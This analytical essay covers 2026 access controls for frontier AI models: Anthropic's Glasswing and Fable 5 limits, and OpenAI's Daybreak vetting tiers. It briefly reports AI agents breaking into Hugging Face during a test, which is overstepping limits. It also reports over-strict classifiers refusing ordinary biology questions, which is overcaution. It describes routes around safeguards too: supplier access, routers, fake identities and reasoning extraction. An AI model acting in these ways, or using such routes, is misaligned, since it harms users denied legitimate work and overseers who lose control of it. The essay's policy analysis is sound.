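Anthropic published much more about a separate project, in which it scanned over 1,000 open-source programs itself. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of that severity to the programs' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

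The table shows what happened next for flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and repairs come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from Anthropic's public tally. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
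| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports repaired | 6% | 12% |

The November column includes flaws found by other Claude models. By then, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed that 94% were real. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, so some of these may be false alarms.

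Repairs sped up, but reports arrived faster than maintainers could fix the flaws. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws between the two dates, a little over three a day. At that pace, the reports still open in November would take nearly four years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more. Maintainers probably fixed more than 532, since they sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but the backlog is still far too large to clear within the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had in mind.

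In May Anthropic put the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks. That average could include only flaws already repaired, and the programme was just over six weeks old, so it left out all the slow cases. By the November count, even if all 629 repairs had been to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by that date would have had no known repair more than five months later. Maintainers usually get 90 days before the finder publishes the details.

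Part of the delay comes from overloaded maintainers. Several told Anthropic that they were short of people, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Many maintainers work unpaid and were already receiving large numbers of poor reports that other people had written with AI. Anthropic also warns that a published fix may not be widely installed. For example, a hospital that postpones updates because it can't switch off its systems remains exposed to a flaw its supplier fixed months ago.

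Some of the reports also matter less than they first appeared to. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's records about five months into the project. He found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He also found that Anthropic's summary claimed 421 repairs while its detailed ledger listed 202, and that maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic told them. Anthropic has since corrected some of its numbers. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total number of reports fell from October to November because many had turned out to be duplicates.

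The partners may have had more success fixing their 10,000 flaws, because large companies pay engineers to fix their own code. Anthropic reports that business customers of its Claude Security product repaired over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, a speed it attributes largely to their owning the code. However, those customers were using Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Defenders could evidently do a lot without Mythos Preview, so only some of the repairs since April count as benefits of the head start.

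This suggests that the head start helped well-staffed companies considerably but open-source projects little. Anthropic acknowledged in May that finding flaws was no longer the slow part. More time with the model would not help a volunteer who already has 50 unread reports. Money and engineers would help more. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it pays in credits for using Claude. These may be useful for writing repairs but cannot be used to hire people to review them.

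### The charge of marketing

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks the programme worked mainly as publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls it a "fantastic PR move" and complains that journalists repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objects that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

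Anthropic had an obvious interest in the attention, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very good, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But that interest doesn't show that the claim was false. AISI, a government body that was not selling the model, found a clear improvement over the next best model.

Schneier's denial is about finding flaws, which was only part of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though it says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. So Schneier could be largely right about finding flaws, and Anthropic could still have had good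 reason to keep the model from attackers. The number of flaws the model found, which Anthropic publicised most, is weak evidence of how dangerous it would be in attackers' hands.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of general caution, while Anthropic could point to a specific danger. He expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could use Mythos. This assumes that attackers would have got past any safeguards on a public version. Anthropic expected this too, saying in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

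Anthropic has tried to let others check its findings without revealing them early. For each flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When the description later appears, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic has not altered it. This partly answers Schneier's complaint about trust. But a matching hash cannot show that a flaw was serious, and the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records.

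A fairer test of Mythos Preview's advantage would run it and a public model on the same code with the same budget. Maintainers could judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

### Unauthorised access

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of members of a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Its report, relayed in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), cited documents and a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), the group met on Discord, a chat service, and one member had a link to such a supplier.

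The accounting firm SingerLewak's briefing *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that by 29 April Anthropic had not named the supplier, explained how the access happened, or said whether any of the model's answers had spread further.

The group apparently did no damage, but it exposed a weakness in the arrangement. Anthropic had vetted its partners carefully and chosen not to block their requests, and anyone who got in through a supplier would presumably have had the same freedom. The monitoring was designed to detect dangerous requests, so it would have caught little from people who asked about other things, which may explain how the group continued for two weeks. A hostile intelligence service could have done the same for a while, but it would have risked detection once it started looking for exploits.

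Reports of access by a group linked to China are disputed. AInauten News' *China may have accessed Mythos* (2026) summarises a Semafor report that White House officials were worried about such access, and that this worry contributed to the June order against foreign nationals. The White House has not confirmed this, and Trump's adviser David Sacks publicly attributed the order to the risk of jailbreaks instead. Anthropic told Semafor that the government had not raised China in their discussions about the order. It is unclear whether the worry concerned Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5.

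Adding partners makes leaks more likely. If each organisation had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If they all had direct access to an unrestricted model, leaks would be practically certain.

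In August Anthropic began offering a way around this problem. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never talks to the model, so can't ask it for an exploit. A thief who stole the customer's password would get much less than the Discord group did, but might still learn about flaws in the customer's own code, which could be enough to attack that customer.

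### Who waited and who was refused

All 11 partners that Anthropic named in April were headquartered in the United States. European bodies mostly had to wait for the June expansion, though AISI tested the model in April. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got access in that expansion. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a list from the same newspaper that includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

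The delay lasted about eight weeks. For widely used software, it probably did little harm, because a fix from Microsoft or Apple reaches European customers as quickly as American ones. It mattered more for systems that only Europeans use, such as a national health service's software, which no American partner had reason to scan. During the delay, European agencies also could not judge for themselves how urgent the threat was, so they had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI published.

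Anthropic also reportedly turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access at a meeting in Singapore. The company's ban on customers in China already ruled this out. A think tank would probably not have qualified anyway, since the programme was for organisations that build or run important software. A Chinese hospital network or power company would be a harder case. It has the same defensive need as its French counterpart, but access that let it find flaws in its own systems would also let it find flaws in other people's. Chinese users still benefit from repairs to open-source software, which anyone can install.

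### A private company as gatekeeper

Anthropic decided which organisations, and in effect which countries, could prepare first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to vet experts and control how they use a model, and does not object to having levels of access. It asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and what those left out can do about it. Anthropic has given only partial answers. It published its broad aim of protecting software that very many people depend on, but its launch and expansion announcements did not describe a scoring system, an independent reviewer or a means of appeal.

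Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the choice of partners. Amazon and Google, two of the first, had invested billions of dollars in the company and sell its models through their cloud services. Both would probably have been on any sensible list, because so much of the internet runs on their systems. JPMorganChase is a less obvious choice. Microsoft's repairs to Windows also protect its customers, but most of the benefit of repairing a bank's internal systems stays with that bank, so a smaller bank could reasonably ask why its rival got access first.

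The best reply is that somebody had to choose quickly, and no public body had been set up to do it. Waiting for one would have meant either releasing the model to everyone or leaving the flaws unrepaired. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might take over such work in the medium term. The reply becomes less convincing with time, because six months later Anthropic was still running the programme and had designed its new access levels itself.

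Government control would not automatically be fairer. RUSI criticises a US executive order of June 2026 that provides for the government to see some models before anyone else, under a classified threshold. It contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose published rules set out when officials may demand access to a model to evaluate it. The Act shows that an access rule can be public, though it does not settle which hospitals or banks should get a model first. Anthropic could publish its criteria and its reasons for rejecting applicants without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

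Small organisations have a different complaint. AISI's tests showed the clearest danger in networks like theirs, but the first Glasswing partners included some of the best-defended companies in the world. Anthropic says that small organisations run software made by large ones, so fixing flaws at the source protects them too. That is true if they install the updates, but it doesn't help with badly configured networks or reused passwords.

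The August changes brought Mythos 5 to more defenders, but only customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could run its scans in Claude Security, which scans code the customer owns. A dental practice with an old server has no code to scan and needs someone to install updates and check the backups. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes Jim Sherlock, a security researcher at ProCircular, who advised companies to spend five minutes on Anthropic's news and then return to their own updates. AISI gave similar advice after testing the model, recommending regular updates, strong access controls, secure settings and thorough logging, none of which requires access to Mythos.

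## OpenAI's identity checks for cyber models

OpenAI lets people apply for access to its cyber models and checks who they are, whereas Anthropic chose the partners that could use Mythos Preview. OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with an identity check for individuals, and by November it had several tiers with different requirements.

### How the tiers developed

OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that the company often can't tell a defender from an attacker by the request alone, so safeguards against attackers had hindered honest work. OpenAI therefore decided to consider the person as well as the request. Users who verified their identity would meet fewer obstacles, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could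 ask to join an invitation-only programme.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added more tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. This model refused less security work and could help with reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At first, only security vendors, organisations and researchers that OpenAI had vetted could use GPT-5.4-Cyber.

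By May OpenAI had a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. A blog post, *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (2026), describes four levels of access at that time. Anyone could use ordinary GPT-5.5 without a check. Individuals who verified their identity got fewer refusals on defensive work, and an organisation could ask its OpenAI representative to give a whole team the same access. Only researchers OpenAI had invited could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

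According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* describes Blue as offering OpenAI's flagship models with some security controls turned off. Red members also got a new specialised model, which they could use for offensive work such as authorised attacks on a client's network to test its defences.

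GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, and Blue membership alone does not change that. The table gives the rules at the end of November 2026, as OpenAI described them.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What OpenAI checks | What the user gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Nothing specific to cyber work | General models with standard safeguards |
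| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments that OpenAI approves | Identity, intended use and risk, plus account security for individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, but not individual applicants | A separate review of the organisation | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
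| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with approval for this model | A further review and the organisation's security setup | GPT-6 Cyber, with fewer refusals |

OpenAI has required more vetting as its models have improved. A verified individual can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on Astra only an organisation with Red approval can. OpenAI says it is working to offer Blue members fewer refusals on Astra too. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities, which helps explain why GPT-6 Cyber requires extra approval.

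### What the checks establish

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. The user needs this small device to log in, so a thief who steals only the password can't use the model. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the new account-security rules.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a different procedure for organisations. After an organisation submits a form, the verification company Persona checks the business. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is suitable and which tiers it may use. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen other people's security, but doesn't say how much this affects its decision. Signing a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Red members must make their staff log in through a single company system. By default,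 GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

These checks can show that a person or company is real, but not that they mean no harm. Suppose a consultant asks GPT-5.6 Cyber to attack a bank's network. The work is legitimate if the bank hired him to test its defences, and a crime otherwise. His passport and company registration would be the same in both cases. OpenAI requires members to work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, but it would have to see the bank's agreement to know whether he had that permission.

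Identity checks may deter misuse because the police would have a name to start from. OpenAI also keeps monitoring approved users. If their requests look suspicious enough, it may suspend their access for seven days, though they can ask its support staff to restore it sooner. OpenAI warns that its systems may occasionally flag honest security work.

### Services that pass users through

Vetting a customer achieves little if that customer gives strangers access. Many people reach OpenAI's models through routers and gateways, which are services that forward their users' requests to an AI developer. Even if OpenAI knows the service well, it may know nothing about the person who typed the request.

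A hacker banned by OpenAI can open an account with a router, which sends his requests to OpenAI mixed with those of its other users. OpenAI can then suspend the router, cutting off all its users, or let the hacker continue. It therefore asks businesses to attach a separate identifier to each end user, and warns that it may otherwise suspend the whole organisation. The identifier helps OpenAI tell one user's requests from another's, but doesn't reveal a name. The hacker could also get a new identifier by opening another account with the router.

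Since 20 November 2026, intermediaries have needed OpenAI's review and approval to give other people direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the rule on 21 October, and that an app that uses a model in its own features does not need approval for that alone. It also reports that approved services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement already banned customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. The new rule mainly lets OpenAI inspect legitimate intermediaries before they start, since criminals who resell stolen accounts are unlikely to apply for approval.

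The exception for apps may be hard to apply. A travel app that uses a model to write itineraries gives its users little control over the model. A programming assistant with an open text box may pass on almost any request, yet its maker could reasonably call that a feature. Daybreak is stricter and lets members use their access only for internal work. Security companies that want to build OpenAI's cyber abilities into their products have to join a separate partner programme, whose members include Cloudflare and Cisco, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

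The same policy update banned customers from using OpenAI's models to train competing ones. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) describes a campaign in July to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer, which is valuable training material. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that fitted the campaign's pattern. OpenAI later found a related group of more than 15,000 users and tightened its controls on new accounts.

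Each account sent fewer than four of these requests on average, so few accounts would have looked unusual on their own. Checking each new customer does little against someone who can create thousands of accounts. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI shares Anthropic's worry that copied models will lack safeguards. An attacker with such a copy would not need to pass any vetting. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer protections.

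### Open application and a chosen list

In its April announcement, OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria that a largely automatic system could apply to anyone. It made a similar complaint in June, when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

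The main advantage of open application is that a developer doesn't have to know who needs the model. A student who maintains a small program used by thousands of hospitals can apply for Daybreak Blue, but Anthropic was less likely to think of that student than of Microsoft or the Linux Foundation when it chose partners for Project Glasswing.

A developer with a short list can examine each member more closely and has fewer accounts to watch, but it tends to favour organisations it already knows. Published criteria reduce this problem only if the developer uses little discretion in applying them. OpenAI's principle applies best to Blue. For Red and GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI judges organisations one by one, which is fairly close to picking a list from the applicants. Anthropic has moved in the other direction by letting security professionals apply to its October programme.

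Both methods turn away honest people, but not the same ones. OpenAI's procedure excludes several groups:

- **Independent researchers** can apply for Blue but not for Red. A freelancer who is as skilled as a bank's security team therefore has to make do with the standard safeguards on Astra.
- **People without accepted documents** can't complete the identity check. Some refugees would probably have this problem, and so would people whose name differs between two documents.
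- **Defenders in poor countries** may struggle to pay for a subscription and a suitable key. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, whatever the applicant's record.
- **Some employees** can't turn on the required account security because their employer manages the account. If the employer hasn't joined Daybreak, they may have no way in.

OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure operators, charities and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access but does not promise that they will qualify. Credits would not help an applicant who lacks an accepted document.

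Harmful users can also pass the checks. A criminal might buy someone else's identity or set up a small security company with a plausible website. A government hacker might be able to use his real passport and name his real employer. An approved company can also hire a dishonest engineer. Choosing partners by hand makes a fake company less likely to succeed but does little about dishonest staff. Outsiders still reached Mythos Preview through a supplier.

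OpenAI says it corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and told the users to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. It has not said how many people lost access or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

### Why an accurate check rejects mostly honest people

Most people who apply for a defensive security programme are probably honest, so wrongful rejections are hard to avoid even with a good check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 honest defenders and 20 attackers apply, and that the check judges 95% of each group correctly. It rejects 19 attackers and 500 defenders, so fewer than 4% of the rejected applicants are attackers.

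In general, if a attackers and b honest people apply, the share of rejected applicants who are attackers is:

(d × a) ÷ (d × a + w × b)

Here d is the share of attackers the check rejects, and w is the share of honest people it rejects. When b is much larger than a, even a small w produces more rejections than a large d. If the applicants included 1,000 attackers instead of 20, the same check would still reject 500 honest people, but it would also reject 950 attackers, about two-thirds of all rejections.

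The next table goes back to 20 attackers and shows what happens if OpenAI makes the check more lenient or stricter. These numbers are also invented.

| Check | Attackers rejected | Attackers admitted | Honest people rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient (d = 50%, w = 1%) | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Medium (d = 95%, w = 5%) | 19 | 1 | 500 |
| Strict (d = 100%, w = 20%) | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |

Moving from the medium check to the strict one stops one more attacker and turns away another 1,500 defenders. That tradeoff could be right for GPT-6 Cyber, if one attacker could use it to shut down a power grid. The tradeoff is much harder to justify for Blue, where an attacker gains less. Tiers also make wrongful rejections less harmful, because a rejected defender can still use the general models with standard safeguards.

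A second review can correct some mistakes. Suppose that, after the medium check, staff look again at all 519 rejected applicants and let in 450 of the 500 honest people and 2 of the 19 attackers. Wrongful rejections fall from 500 to 50, while the number of attackers admitted rises from 1 to 3. OpenAI's support staff cannot do this for Daybreak, because they may not override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Some applicants can try again, but an honest person who doesn't know what went wrong may well fail again.

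The example treats all attackers alike, which is probably too optimistic. If well-funded groups are the best at evasion, a check that stops 95% of attackers could still let in the most dangerous of them.

Nobody outside OpenAI can replace the invented numbers with real ones, because by the end of November 2026 the company had published no figures on rejected applications, successful appeals or abuse by approved users. Its April statement about thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams gives only a rough idea of the programme's size. Anthropic does publish its total numbers of bans and appeals.

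OpenAI could publish the number of applications and rejections for each tier and country without helping attackers much. An outside auditor could also submit test applications, some from real security researchers and some with forged documents, to estimate how often the process rejects legitimate users and how often it accepts forgeries. This test would not measure how often the process accepts criminals who apply under their own names.

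### A proposal for three tiers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose rules for all AI systems, not only those used for cyber work. They write for the SAFE AI Foundation and want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign systems to three tiers:

| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Learning | Education, with systems of limited ability | Anyone, without giving a name, and the weights can be public |
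| 2. Exploration | Research, development and business | Users who register, with stricter checks for more capable systems |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable systems and those with the gravest consequences | Vetted organisations with a legitimate purpose, whose use the operator records |

The body would judge a system by its capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. It would then assign the highest tier that any of these factors indicated. A moderately capable model that could work unsupervised for long periods might therefore fall into the third tier. A developer could not avoid that tier by calling the model educational.

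OpenAI gives different people different versions of the same model, while Toh and Jain classify the system itself. A strict reading of their rule would put GPT-6 Astra in the third tier because of its capability. Ordinary subscribers, who can now use it with standard safeguards, would lose it unless a vetted organisation gave them access. Good safeguards would not prevent this, because Toh and Jain let a strong safety record widen access only within a tier. Their plan could therefore restrict public access much more than Daybreak does.

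The proposal contains no measurements of its own. Toh and Jain state that permitted access should fall as capability, autonomy and possible harm rise, and they draw curves to illustrate this. This is a recommendation, which no experiment could show to be false, although they call it the model's prediction. Their evidence comes from other researchers, who removed the safety training from open-weight models cheaply, in one case for under $200. That supports keeping the weights of dangerous models private, but it does not show that identity checks would keep attackers out of the upper tiers, or how many honest users they would reject.

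Toh and Jain accept that weights leak, that some developers will publish anyway, and that restricting the best systems concentrates power. Their most useful suggestion, which Shevlane also made, may be to let someone other than the developer set the rules. An independent body would still need error rates to decide how strict each tier should be.

### Harm without a malicious user

Vetting addresses harm that a user intends, but a model can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the agents, so no identity check on customers could have prevented the breach. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing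 a loss of control.

If an approved customer such as a bank tells an agent to test the bank's network, the agent might go on to attack a supplier's. OpenAI advises developers of such systems to check that each proposed action is permitted before the agent takes it, restrict which files and networks the agent can reach, and block its actions whenever nobody is available to review them.

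## Limits on AI and biology research

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to the approved partners in Project Glasswing. Both run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from calling all existing safeguards inadequate to selling a public version.

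Fable 5's safeguard classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. It admitted it had made the classifiers stricter than it would like in order to release the model sooner. Scientists bore much of the burden, particularly biologists and AI researchers.

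### Weaker answers without warning

Fable 5 also had a limit on work to develop large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. The limit covered tasks such as preparing data for a model's main training, spreading that training across many computers, and designing specialised AI chips. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page system card, where it reports its safety tests.

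*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text. Users would not be told when this limit applied, and no other model would answer instead. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. Anthropic might change the prompt before the model processed it, adjust signals inside the model as it ran, or add a small set of retrained parameters.

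Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large. If the limit fell on exactly 0.1% of organisations and they used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, it would have weakened about 30% of their use. AI laboratories probably use it much more than average, which would make the share lower.

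Researchers objected within hours of the release. Late on 10 June, Anthropic responded that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," but Anthropic kept the limit itself.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly and interfere with fewer harmless requests. This is a real advantage, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports Anthropic's warning that users might see more false alarms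 once the safeguard is visible. But hiding a safeguard leaves honest users unable to notice its mistakes or complain about them.

### What hidden changes do to research

Scientists testing a model need to know which model produced the answers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that the limits, and especially the secrecy, would stop academics from measuring Fable 5's abilities.

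Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher tests Fable 5 on 200 programming tasks. The model would normally solve 80% of them, but 40 of the tasks trigger the hidden limit, and on those it solves only 30%. It solves 128 of the ordinary tasks and 12 of the others, so she publishes a score of 70%, and nothing in her data would show that the limit had lowered it. With visible switching, she would know that Opus 4.8 had answered 40 of the tasks and could report Fable 5's score on the other 160, which is 80%.

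The limit can also harm research that uses Claude only as a tool. A laboratory might ask Fable 5 to write code to compare a new training method with an old one. If the limit made the code for the new method slightly worse, the laboratory could conclude that a good method doesn't work. Careful researchers check such code, but a mistake that only makes a program less efficient is easy to miss. Nobody seems to have published an example of a result spoiled like this, and Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within about two days.

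Secretly weakening a model also makes it harder to tell whether the model is dangerous. One risk Anthropic assesses is that its model might undermine research at other AI developers of its own accord. An outside laboratory that noticed Fable 5 doing poor work on a training system could not have told whether the model was misbehaving or Anthropic's safeguard was working as planned.

Anthropic published the policy but hid each use of the limit. Publishing the policy let critics object before many people had relied on the model, but it also gave every AI researcher, including the great majority whom the limit never affected, a reason to doubt disappointing answers. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote after the reversal that the secrecy had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. He added in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that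 he could now easily test whether Fable 5 was restricting his work.

### Safety or competition

The limit hinders companies that want to compete with Anthropic, so critics doubted that its purpose was safety. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called the limit a market entrenchment tactic. He did not object in principle to the cyber and biology limits, which Anthropic disclosed to users when they applied. He asked why Anthropic had not built the same kind of classifier for AI research if it considered the danger serious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the episode strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopoly.

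Some of the evidence for a commercial motive comes from Anthropic itself. It defended the limit partly by noting that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. A heading in its system card refers to the original version of the limit as "competitive use safeguards". The company had filed confidentially to go public about a week before the release, and investors would value a lead that rivals could not close by using Claude.

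Anthropic's safety argument is that faster AI development is itself a risk, because a model that helps build better models leaves less time to test each new one and prepare for its effects. Anthropic says it is particularly concerned about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without equivalent safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. After the reversal, it added a national security reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson as saying the limits stop adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips and erode the American lead.

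In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others develop frontier models, even if its reasons are partly competitive. However, he considers the secrecy a serious mistake. He thus separates two complaints that were often made together, that Anthropic withheld help and that it pretended to give it.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast.ai, drew the opposite conclusion from the same worry about speed. He argued that if the aim is to slow AI development, the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it, so that nobody pushes the frontier forward while the others catch up. Anthropic does the reverse, since its own staff use Mythos 5 for AI research. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* summarises an essay in which Anthropic favoured having the option of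 a worldwide slowdown but would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers might catch up. That position is consistent for someone who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals. A weakness of Howard's plan is that the developers who caught up would have no reason to stop there.

Anthropic's tests also indicate roughly how much the limit could slow anyone down. The company reported that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI. These findings make it unlikely that access to Fable 5 would have greatly sped up a competitor's work, though a rival with weaker engineers might gain more than Anthropic did. Even a smaller gain could matter if it built up over several generations of models.

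The limit probably has little effect on the richest American competitors, since OpenAI and Google can use their own models. Anyone else can fall back on Opus 4.8 or buy a model from another company, but the limit has more effect on those without a frontier model of their own, such as university researchers, start-ups and builders of open models. It also applies to Chinese laboratories that evade Anthropic's regional ban. The safety argument is more convincing in their case because they have the computing power to use the help and have already shown they will break the terms of service to get it.

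Lambert suggested vetting researchers at universities and non-profits, then giving those who pass the model without the limit. He thinks science advances only if many independent people can test an idea, which resembles the older case for open publication. Anthropic's response to such a proposal would also be evidence of its motives. Admitting academics who publish on safety but build no rival product would cost the company few sales, so a refusal would be hard to explain by competition alone, and even harder to explain by safety.

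### Biology requests and vetted scientists

At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, which affected biologists far more than other customers. When Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" the day after the release, the question triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease could be restricted by both the biology limit and the limit on AI development.

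Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it could no longer be sure this was enough, because its models had become better at laboratory science. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Gene therapy researchers want this ability, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

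The system card gives a more mixed picture of the danger. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to create new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Specialists who tested the model praised its command of the literature, but they also found arithmetic mistakes and made-up figures stated as confidently as those it had looked up.

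In one of the trials behind these judgments, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three others had only the internet. Anthropic reported that the model gave significant help, but with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result.

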